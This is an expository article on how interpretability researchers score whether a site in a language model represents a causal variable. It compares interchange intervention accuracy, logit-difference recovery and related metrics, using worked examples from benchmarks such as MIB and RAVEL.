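# Metrics for scoring where a language model represents a causal variable

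## What is being scored: a variable, a site and a featurizer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the step-by-step computation inside a trained neural network. Researchers often start with a hypothesis about how a language model might solve a task. They name the hypothesis's intermediate quantities, called causal variables, and look for the places inside the model that hold them. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis might be the method taught in school, with the carry digit as one of its variables. For questions about cities, the variables might be a city's country, continent and language.

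An account of this kind predicts how interfering with the model should change its output. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with the sum 17 + 25. The method taught in school carries a 1 and gives 42. If the carry is changed to 0, its value in 30 + 47, the same method gives 32. So if some part of a language model holds the carry digit, giving that part the state it has during 30 + 47 should make the model complete 17 + 25 with 32, an answer we would not otherwise expect.

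Researchers score the outcome of this test with at least four metrics: interchange intervention accuracy, logit-difference recovery, KL-based faithfulness, and a pair of cause and isolation scores. The metrics can disagree about the same intervention, and understanding why requires knowing what the intervention does to the model.

### Layers, the residual stream and logits

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama2-7B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied this model in *RAVEL*, a dataset for testing interpretability methods on facts about cities, people and objects.

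A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier token positions, and its feedforward block transforms the vector at a single position. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, both add their output to it. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

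$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Everything a block contributes has to pass through the residual stream, which makes it a natural place to look for a variable. A site is a combination of one layer and one token position, and it picks out one activation vector.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are the logits. Their absolute level means nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged. What counts is the gaps, because the last operation, the softmax, exponentiates each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

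$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities for the next token are the output distribution. As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and only three next tokens are possible: Europe with a logit of 5, Asia with 1 and Africa with 0. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 98%, 2% and less than 1%.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

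An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, needs two prompts. The base input is the one whose answer the researcher watches, here "Paris is in the continent of". The counterfactual input supplies the replacement activation, here "Tokyo is in the continent of". (Heimersheim and Nanda call these the destination and source prompts.) For the site, take some layer at the last token of the city's name, which is where Huang and colleagues intervene. The procedure is then:

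1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store the activation vector at the site, $h_c$.
2. Run the model on the base input up to the same site, where it has the vector $h_b$.
3. Map both vectors into a new set of coordinates, the features, with a function $\mathcal{F}$. This function is the featurizer.
4. Among the base run's features, overwrite the chosen ones with their values from the counterfactual run and leave the others alone.
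5. Map the mixed features back into an ordinary activation vector, put it in the place of $h_b$, and let the remaining layers compute.
6. Read the output.

With a mask $m$ that is 1 for each chosen feature and 0 for each of the others, steps 3 to 5 come down to one line:

$$h' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal{F}(h_c) + (1-m) \odot \mathcal{F}(h_b)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The patch changes nothing before the site and no other token position at that layer. It affects the answer only because attention blocks in later layers, working at the end of the prompt, read from the position of the city's name. Attention reads only backwards, so the activation at "Tokyo" cannot depend on the words that follow it. The counterfactual prompt therefore does not have to mention continents, and Huang and colleagues also use sentences such as "Tokyo is a large city".

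The intervention borrows feature values from another run because the model does reach those values. Huang and colleagues argue that most conceivable interventions would set a representation to values that no input ever produces, and that the model's behaviour in such a state is weak evidence of its behaviour in normal use.

Now suppose a researcher performs this intervention at two different layers, A and B. All the logits below are invented.

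| Run | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run (Paris) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run (Tokyo) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Base run, patched at layer A | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Base run, patched at layer B | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The patch at layer A leaves Africa unchanged and brings Asia close to Europe, but Europe is still slightly higher. The patch at layer B makes Asia the highest, but it also raises Africa from 0 to 3.0, which nothing in either prompt explains.

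The researcher then makes the same swap while the model processes a different base prompt, "People in Paris speak". Patching at layer A leaves the answer as French, but patching at layer B changes it to Japanese, even though the swapped features were supposed to carry only the continent. Which layer represents the continent better depends on what one counts.

### Choosing the coordinates

The third step, the mapping into features, can reverse the result. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" when the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8.

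Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron holds the first input. On the base input (0, 1) the neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and on the counterfactual input (1, 1) they take 0.60 and 1.28. Swapping in the first input from the counterfactual should give "true", since both inputs would then be 1. Swapping the first neuron instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false", so the hypothesis fails. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which is "true", so the hypothesis passes when the first input is assigned to that coordinate. The layer represents the first input along a direction that involves both neurons.

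Several featurizers are in regular use, and they differ in how they arrive at their coordinates.

**Full-vector patching** uses no featurizer and swaps the whole activation vector, so everything the model has computed about Tokyo at that site replaces everything it has computed about Paris. This can show that a site matters for the answer, but it cannot separate the continent from the language.

**Differential binary masking (DBM)**, which Mueller and colleagues call desiderata-based masking, keeps the vector's existing coordinates and learns which to swap. During training, each coordinate gets a blend of its base and counterfactual values. The training loss is lower when the blend makes the model output the counterfactual answer, and a penalty on mask size limits how many coordinates are swapped.

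**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the orthogonal directions along which a collection of activation vectors varies most, and uses them as the features. It doesn't use labels for variables such as continent or language, so researchers still have to find out which components encode which variable.

**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are small networks trained to represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and then reconstruct the vector from those features. Huang and colleagues trained theirs with 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The reconstruction is never quite exact, so mapping a vector into SAE features and back alters it even when no features are swapped. Huang and colleagues warn that the method becomes less faithful to the model as this error grows. The other featurizers in this list can be inverted exactly, up to rounding.

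**Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns the directions themselves. The researcher fixes their number, $k$, and gradient descent adjusts them until swapping along them makes the model produce the output that the causal hypothesis predicts. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. If the $k$ orthonormal directions are the columns of a matrix $R$, the patched vector is

$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_c - h_b)$$

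so that only the part of the vector inside the learned subspace changes. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a second demand to the training: on prompts about other attributes, the same swap should leave the answer as it was. A further variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace as well.

PCA, SAE and DAS features are all linear as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines the term, meaning that a feature's value comes from projecting the activation vector onto a line. A model need not store its variables that way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the MIB tasks in which the only team that worked on localising variables improved on earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

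DBM, DAS and MDAS train directly on the outcomes of interventions. This gives them an advantage when the same outcome is also the score, which is one reason for the usual practice of testing them on prompt pairs held out from training. PCA and SAEs build their features without intervention outcomes, but someone must still choose which features to swap. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features and keep those with large weights. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues use intervention outcomes to learn a DBM mask over the features. "SAE" therefore refers to different methods in the two benchmarks' results tables, and only the MIB method uses intervention outcomes to select features. This difference may matter a good deal, since *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) stresses that a feature more strongly associated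 with a concept need not have a larger effect when someone intervenes on it.

### What a score belongs to

A score applies to a combination of a variable, a site, a featurizer and a set of input pairs, and changing any of them can change the score. A sentence such as "layer 16 represents the continent" leaves out the featurizer and the input pairs. Geiger and colleagues' small network is an example where only the featurizer changed.

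The variable matters because it determines which output counts as correct. Mueller and colleagues give an example from multiple-choice questions, where the model might first work out the position of the right choice and then look up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its choices A to D and the fourth is right, while the counterfactual question labels its choices Q, R, S and T and the second is right. If the swapped features hold the position, the patched model should output B, the second letter of the base question. If they hold the answer letter, it should output R. If both questions used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would predict B, and the experiment could not distinguish them.

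The choice of input pairs affects which parts of the model patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds the parts that register the language and may miss the recall of the fact entirely. They add that a patching result is evidence only about prompts from the distribution it came from. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

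DAS learns its directions at a site chosen in advance, as *PLOT* (2026) notes, so finding the right site means repeating the whole procedure at each candidate site. Huang and colleagues report a method's best score at any layer, while Mueller and colleagues report both the best layer's score and the average over layers. A method that does very well at one layer and badly at the rest will have a high best score but a mediocre average, and readers can't tell from the phrase "score for DAS" alone which of the two is meant.

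### The several meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers use "faithfulness" for several different quantities, which causes confusion. The word comes from an older discussion about whether an explanation reflects the reasoning a model actually uses. Interpretability researchers later chose different ways to measure it.

In work on causal variables, faithfulness usually means interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the model outputs what the causal hypothesis predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, names IIA as its faithfulness metric. Research on circuits uses the word differently. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly does a task on its own, and researchers test it by disabling the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics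 Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe a standard measure, which is the percentage of the full model's logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one that remains after the rest is disabled. They found that such scores are highly sensitive to exactly how this disabling is done.

Mueller and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their circuit ratio also corrects for a baseline, so a model with every component disabled scores 0 and the full model scores 1. They also complain that circuit researchers use the word for two goals, finding the components that help with a task and finding all the components that affect it, whether they help or hurt.

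Others compare whole output distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lists it among the possible faithfulness metrics for a circuit, with lower values meaning a more faithful circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) argues that KL divergence cannot be compared across tasks because it has no upper limit. It instead uses 1 minus a related, normalised divergence, so higher values mean a more faithful circuit. A "faithfulness of 0.9" can therefore mean that 90% of interventions had the predicted result, that a circuit keeps 90% of a logit gap, or, as a KL divergence, that two output distributions are far apart.

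## Counting correct outputs: interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the patched model gives the answer the causal hypothesis predicts. It uses only the model's answer from each intervention.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the hypothesised step-by-step account, $X$ the variable, $\mathcal{N}$ the language model and $\Pi$ the features that supposedly hold the variable. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$,

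$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's output on $b$ when the features have their values from $c$, and $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the hypothesis's output on $b$ when the variable has its value from $c$. The bracket counts as 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. (Mueller and colleagues print the formula without dividing by the number of pairs, but they describe and report a proportion.)

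In MIB's addition example, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual, setting the carry to 0 makes the predicted answer 32. The patched model scores 1 if it outputs 32. It scores 0 for 42, which it would output if the patch did nothing, and for 77, the counterfactual's answer. It also scores 0 for 31, because IIA counts only exact matches.

### Why outputs are the test

Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and others based IIA on a theory of when a simple account is true of a complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at one location, and then adds $z$, which it keeps at another. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual is (4, 5, 6), the intervention replaces the stored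 sum 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network gives the predicted output for every possible pair of inputs, and the location for $z$ passes the same test, then the hypothesis is an abstraction of the network. Every intervention on the hypothesis then has a counterpart in the network with the same result. On this view, perfect agreement is all it means for the hypothesis to be right about the network's internal steps, so the score leaves out nothing relevant to whether it is right.

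The same paper uses a toy network to show why finding the information in a layer isn't enough. One hidden unit holds $i + j$, a second holds $i + j + k$ and a third holds $k$, but the output depends only on the second. A classifier trained on the first unit would recover $i + j$ perfectly. Yet swapping that unit's value never changes the output, so the output matches the prediction only when $i + j$ is the same in both inputs. If the inputs are random digits, that happens about 7% of the time.

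Real networks rarely agree with a hypothesis on every pair, so researchers need a score for partial agreement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build one from three choices:

- a function that compares the network's outcome with the predicted one
- a probability distribution over the interventions to try
- a statistic that summarises the comparisons

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the version that scores each comparison 1 if the outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. If the counterfactual input is always the same as the base input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy.

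Geiger and his co-authors mention an earlier proposal that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average, so that one bad failure sets the score. A single failure affects an average less, but an average doesn't show where the failures are. An IIA of 95% could mean that errors are scattered across the inputs, or that the hypothesis fails completely on one kind of input that makes up 5% of the set.

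Mueller and colleagues note that IIA for one variable measures only how well that variable matches the features, so the rest of the hypothesised account may still differ from what the model does.

### From BERT to a shared benchmark

The 2021 paper tested the theory on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The hypothesis was a tree of intermediate results, each giving the logical relation between two matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences.

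Geiger and colleagues tested 14 of these variables at 11 of BERT's 12 layers, for a total of 154 experiments that averaged a little over an hour each. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and used every ordered pair, so each location needed a million interventions. For the relation between the two objects, the best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. Classifiers trained on the activations could detect this relation at nearly every location tested, but the interventions succeeded at only a few.

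They did not yet use the name IIA. They reported success rates, but their main measure was the size of the largest set of examples in which swapping between any two, in either direction, gave the predicted label. This is much stricter than an average. If 10% of swaps among 1,000 examples failed at random, the largest such set would have fewer than 50 examples, by a standard estimate for random graphs. The average is easier to compute and compare, and it became the usual score. The 2025 theory paper credits the name to 2022 work by Geiger and others.

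MIB, of which Geiger is a joint first author, turned the procedure into a public benchmark. It uses four open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tests each task on only some of them. The last column of the table shows the share of prompts each model answers correctly before any patching.

| Task | Variables | Models and their accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Carry digit | Llama 3.1 8B (96%), Gemma 2 2B (65%) |
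| Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object | Position of the right choice, answer letter | Llama 3.1 (92%), Gemma 2 (100%), Qwen 2.5 0.5B (100%) |
| Multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren (ARC Easy) | Position of the right choice, answer letter | Llama 3.1 (93%), Gemma 2 (79%) |
| Facts about cities (from RAVEL) | Country, continent, language | Llama 3.1 (66.5%), Gemma 2 (70.5%) |
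| Indirect object identification: choosing the name that completes a sentence such as "John gave an apple to" | Position and identity of the subject's name | GPT-2 Small (92%) |

IIA is the metric for every task except the last, where the hypothesis predicts a logit difference and MIB reports a squared error.

Before scoring, Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model gets the base input or any of the counterfactual inputs wrong. Without this step, a wrong answer after patching might only mean that the model never knew the city's country or couldn't do the sum. The score therefore describes the model only on inputs it answers correctly. This excludes around a third of the prompts on the city task, and any sums that Gemma 2 gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that later work could try to explain the errors too.

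The addition task has 34,400 training examples and 1,000 public test examples, while the colour task has 110 and 50. A single changed answer on the colour task moves the accuracy on one type of counterfactual by at least two percentage points, so small differences between methods on that task mean little.

IIA has since remained the common metric for comparing methods. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), for example, compares the IIA of a new feature-learning method with MIB's published scores.

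### The input pairs decide what the score measures

Two methods' scores are comparable only if they come from the same pairs of base and counterfactual inputs. MIB therefore fixes the pairs, and Arad and colleagues kept this arrangement for their public competition. The pairs must also include some for which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different outputs.

One of MIB's colour questions shows the difficulty. The base question states that salmon meat is pink, then asks what colour it is and offers A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink). MIB makes counterfactuals by changing this question in three ways. The last two columns show what the patched model should answer if the swapped features hold the position of the right choice, and if they hold its letter.

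| Change in the counterfactual | Its own answer | Prediction for position | Prediction for letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| The letters become E, Z, F and L | L | D | L |
| Both | F | C | F |

When only the position changes, both hypotheses predict C, so the pair can't separate them. When only the letters change, the predictions differ, but the position hypothesis predicts the base answer, D, so features that have nothing to do with the question would pass the test for position. The two hypotheses predict different changes to the output, C and F, only when both the position and the letters change.

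MIB's main results average over all three kinds of pair. Features that hold only the letter would score about 33% as a representation of position, because they succeed on the first kind of pair. Features that do nothing would also score 33%, because they succeed on the second. The average can't distinguish these cases, so a middling score for position is hard to interpret without a breakdown by type of pair.

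The addition task had a more serious problem of this kind. Half of its pairs are random and the other half flip the carry, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. (The main text of the MIB paper describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but the carry changes in its example and appendix.) Here are the outputs we'd expect for that pair and the earlier one, depending on what the swapped features encode.

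| What the swapped features hold | 17 + 75, from 11 + 71 | 17 + 25, from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry digit | 82 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |
| Nothing relevant | 92 | 42 |

A model that has already finished the sum and stored the answer will pass the test for the carry on the first pair but fail it on the second. Mueller and colleagues saw this in Llama 3.1. On pairs built to flip the carry, the carry seemed to emerge in the middle layers at the last token, but on random pairs they report "a total failure". They concluded that the features there probably held the tens digit of the answer, which matches the carry perfectly in the pairs built to flip it.

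MIB would have reported a success if it had used only the pairs designed to flip the carry. Those pairs hold most of the sum constant, which reduces unintended effects of the swap. But the more two inputs have in common, the more likely some other quantity is to change along with the variable.

Pairing seems to matter less for training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shuffled which counterfactual prompt went with which base prompt during training, and the score fell by 0.07 points with one training target and 1.34 with another. So a method may learn good features from poorly matched pairs, but those pairs may still be unsuitable for judging the features.

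### The score for doing nothing

Some pairs give the base and counterfactual inputs the same value of the variable. Others ask about something the variable doesn't affect. In both cases the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay as it was, and an intervention that does nothing gets the pair right. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs are like this, doing nothing earns an IIA of $q$. (On MIB this is exact, because filtering has removed every base input that the model gets wrong.)

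For random addition problems, $q$ is about one half. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, so two random problems have the same carry in $0.45^2 + 0.55^2$, or 50.5%, of cases. On the pairs that flip the carry, $q$ is zero. Doing nothing would therefore score about 25% on an equal mix of the two kinds of pairs. Features that hold the tens digit of the answer would score at least 50% on the same mix if they worked perfectly. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma 2's results for the carry as at chance, and its scores, between 29% and 44%, lie between these two figures. The chance level here depends on which uninteresting explanation one wants to rule out.

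On MIB's city task, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the one under test, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%. The 33% for position in the multiple-choice questions comes from the same effect. An IIA of 60% would therefore be a poor result on the city task but a fairly good one for position, and a table that reports both without baselines would mislead readers who compare them.

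In 2021, Geiger and colleagues addressed this by singling out the pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output, which they called impactful. A patch that changes nothing scores zero on these pairs. But because there are only three possible labels, a patch that disrupts the network at random has an even chance of producing the predicted label whenever it changes the original one. A test that uses only impactful pairs also doesn't check whether the swap leaves the output unchanged when it should.

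Including pairs where the output should stay the same restores that check, but it makes a single IIA score harder to interpret. Suppose the output should change in half of the pairs and IIA is 75%. The intervention may have made half of the required changes and left the other outputs unchanged, or it may have made all of the required changes and also changed half of the outputs that should have stayed the same.

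### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

In the invented example of Paris and Tokyo, the predicted answer after swapping the continent is Asia. After the patch at layer A, Europe is still ahead of Asia by 0.2, so IIA is 0. After the patch at layer B, Asia has the highest logit, so IIA is 1. The scores are at opposite extremes even though the Europe and Asia logits each differ by at most 0.3 between the layers, and Asia beats Africa by only 0.1 at layer B.

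With the prompt "People in Paris speak" added to the test set, both layers score 50%. The continent hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay French, and it does at layer A but not at layer B.

IIA can hide partial effects. Suppose a model stores the continent at two sites and adds up what it reads from both. Swapping either one alone might move the logits a little less than halfway towards the new answer. IIA would then be zero at both sites, even though each carries the variable and the model uses it. The problem is less severe over a whole dataset than for a single pair, because the margins vary between cities and a swap near the threshold will produce the new answer for some of them. But if the shortfall is similar for every city, averaging won't reveal the partial effect.

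IIA also scores all failures the same. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model picks the largest of several numbers, reports a second measure alongside IIA and sorts the model's answers after patching into categories. In one case, the original prompt had the numbers 99 and 61, and the altered prompt had 12 and 61. After the intervention on the altered prompt, the model answered 12, which is not the larger number in either pair. The patch had clearly changed something, but IIA scores this the same as a patch with no effect.

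The best defense of ignoring the margin is that the hypothesis is about outputs. The school method for addition gives 32 as the answer but doesn't specify how far the logit for 32 should rise, so a score that depended on the size of the rise would test a claim that isn't part of the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues deliberately ignore the margin in their theory. In their example of a small network with one output neuron for "true" and one for "false", they count the output as "true" whenever the "true" neuron has the larger value, by any margin.

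That reply justifies IIA for hypotheses that predict a particular answer, but it doesn't require a yes-or-no comparison. The same theory allows other comparison functions, and one of its examples uses the numerical distance between two sums. MIB itself uses logits to score circuits, following a recommendation by Zhang and Nanda. Mueller and colleagues remark there that no metric is perfect.

Whether the loss of detail matters depends on the stage of the research. IIA suits a researcher who has a definite hypothesis, a chosen site and well-designed pairs, because it directly measures how often the hypothesis's prediction comes true. It is less useful for scanning hundreds of sites for the first sign of a variable, since many may score zero, and a site that almost works would then look the same as an irrelevant one.

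Training a featurizer has the same difficulty. A small change to a direction usually doesn't change any answers, so IIA stays the same and provides no gradient for training. MIB therefore trains DAS and DBM on cross-entropy, a loss that falls whenever the answer predicted by the causal model becomes more probable, even if it isn't yet the language model's top choice. After training, the benchmark measures IIA by counting the correct answers.

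## Measuring partial effects: logit-difference recovery

Logit-difference recovery measures how far an intervention moves the model from its original answer towards the counterfactual one. Even an effect too small to change the answer therefore gets a score. The calculation uses the logits of just two tokens. If $d$ is the logit of the counterfactual answer minus the logit of the base answer, then

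$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{base}}}{d_{\text{counterfactual}} - d_{\text{base}}}$$

Recovery is 0 when a patch changes nothing and 1 when it moves the logit difference all the way to its value in the counterfactual run. The table gives the figures for the invented example of Paris and Tokyo, where $d$ is the logit for Asia minus the logit for Europe.

| Run | Asia minus Europe | Recovery | Probability of Asia |
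|---|---|---|---|
| Base run (Paris) | −4 | 0 | 2% |
| Counterfactual run (Tokyo) | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| Base run, patched at layer A | −0.2 | 0.475 | 44% |
| Base run, patched at layer B | 0.2 | 0.525 | 37% |

Patching layer A moves the gap by 3.8 out of a possible 8, and patching layer B moves it by 4.2. The layers' IIA scores are 0 and 1, but their recoveries differ by only 0.05.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference in the same way and write that the result "typically lies in [0,1]", but the formula allows values outside this range. Recovery is negative when a patch makes the model favour its original answer more than it did before patching. It exceeds 1 when the patched model favours the counterfactual answer more strongly than the unpatched model does in the counterfactual run.

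The second case can happen because some parts of a model make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a set of components that leaves these parts out may seem to recover more than 100% of the model's performance. Similarly, a patch at one site could copy information that raises the logit for Asia in the Tokyo run without copying whatever lowers it. A recovery of 1.3 is therefore no better than 1. It means the patch had a larger effect than changing the whole prompt.

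The fraction also becomes unstable when the base and counterfactual runs have nearly the same gap. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten the denominator is 8 and a patch moves the gap by 4, for a recovery of 0.5. In the tenth pair, the model gives the two cities similar logits in both runs, so the denominator is only 0.4, and the patch moves the gap by 2. That pair's recovery is 5, which raises the average to 0.95. The patch then appears to recover nearly the full difference, although it usually recovers half.

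Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 0.52 instead. *A Implies B* (2024) uses this method to study how Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models solve short logic problems, such as "A or B implies C. D implies E." The counterfactual prompt asks about E instead of C, which changes the first word of the proof the model should write. Most feedforward blocks in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored below 0.1, while a small set of attention heads scored much higher. Averaging first gives more weight to pairs with wide gaps.

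### Why measure in logits

The total in the softmax formula cancels when we compare two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{Asia}}}{p_{\text{Europe}}} = z_{\text{Asia}} - z_{\text{Europe}}$$

The logit difference is thus the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. For instance, a difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1.

The main argument for using it is that the residual stream adds up the blocks' outputs and the unembedding matrix acts on that sum. If block $i$ adds the vector $\Delta_i$ at the last token, and $u$ stands for a token's column in the unembedding matrix, then

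$$z_{\text{Asia}} - z_{\text{Europe}} \approx \sum_i (u_{\text{Asia}} - u_{\text{Europe}}) \cdot \Delta_i$$

The sum includes the token's initial vector, and $\Delta_i$ includes the final normalisation's scale. Each block contributes some number of logits to the gap. The relation is approximate because the scale depends on the whole vector, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that the scale varies little between examples in trained models.

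Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with an attention head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that appears twice in the prompt. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the head raises the logit difference between Mary and John by 1, whatever the rest of the model is doing. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but it can't easily multiply that difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability, so they regard the logit difference as closer to the model's mechanism.

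The argument is strongest for blocks that write directly to the answer. A patch in an early layer also changes what later blocks compute, and those blocks may not respond linearly. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the gap it receives, and claim only that the approach seems to work well in practice.

Where contributions do add up, recovery shows the partial effects that IIA misses. For the model that stores the continent at two sites, a patch at either site that moves the gap from −4 to −0.4 has a recovery of 0.45. Recovery can also show a partial effect when other components compensate for a disrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves about 30% for a continuous metric to measure.

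### The contrast with probability

Probability is continuous too, but the same change in logits can have very different effects on it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that adding 2 to a logit can raise its token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. With two possible answers, for example, widening the logit gap from 0 to 2 raises the leading answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but widening it from 4.5 to 6.5 raises that probability only from 98.9% to 99.8%.

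They show the consequence in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17 the logit difference rises modestly, but the probability jumps, and after layer 18 the probability is close to its ceiling and hardly moves. The rank of the correct answer is flat except for a jump around layer 15, where the answer's logit overtakes those of the last competitors. A researcher who plotted only probability would probably pick out layer 17 as important, and one who plotted only rank would probably pick layer 15. The logit difference doesn't support singling out layer 17 so sharply.

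Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda demonstrate this on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where GPT-2 Small has two attention heads known to lower the correct name's logit. They patched activations from the original prompt, one head at a time, into a prompt with the names exchanged. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads caused a drop of 0.022 and went undetected, whereas both were detected when they measured the effect by logit difference.

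When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005 before patching, and the probability metric missed both heads. They therefore advise against using probability as a general metric. They also found that probability and logit difference gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

### Partial credit beside accuracy

Makelov and colleagues report both logit-difference and accuracy scores for the same patches, also on IOI with GPT-2 Small. One of their prompts is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and it is paired with a prompt that swaps the two names in the first sentence. The variable is the position of the repeated name, John. Later attention heads use this position to suppress John as an answer. If a patch reverses the position, they suppress Mary instead, and the model should answer John.

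Both unpatched prompts have Mary as their answer, by a similar margin. The usual recovery formula would therefore divide by a number close to zero. Makelov and colleagues divide by the base gap alone. With $g$ as Mary's logit minus John's, their fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{base}}}$$

An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means that the two names are tied, and 200% means that John leads by as much as Mary did. In the Paris example, where the base and counterfactual gaps are equal and opposite, FLDD is exactly twice the recovery, which gives 95% at layer A and 105% at layer B. The model still answers Europe at layer A, so an FLDD of 95% does not mean almost complete success.

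Their interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name. All patches below are at the last token in layer 8.

| What the patch swaps | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those activations, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
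| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction that most shifts later heads' attention between the names | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because of results like the one in the second row. Several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently closes half the gap is important even if it almost never changes the answer. They argue that three such components together would reliably change it. This is true if the effects add, because three times 46.7% is 140%, while two components would reach 93.4%, just short of a tie.

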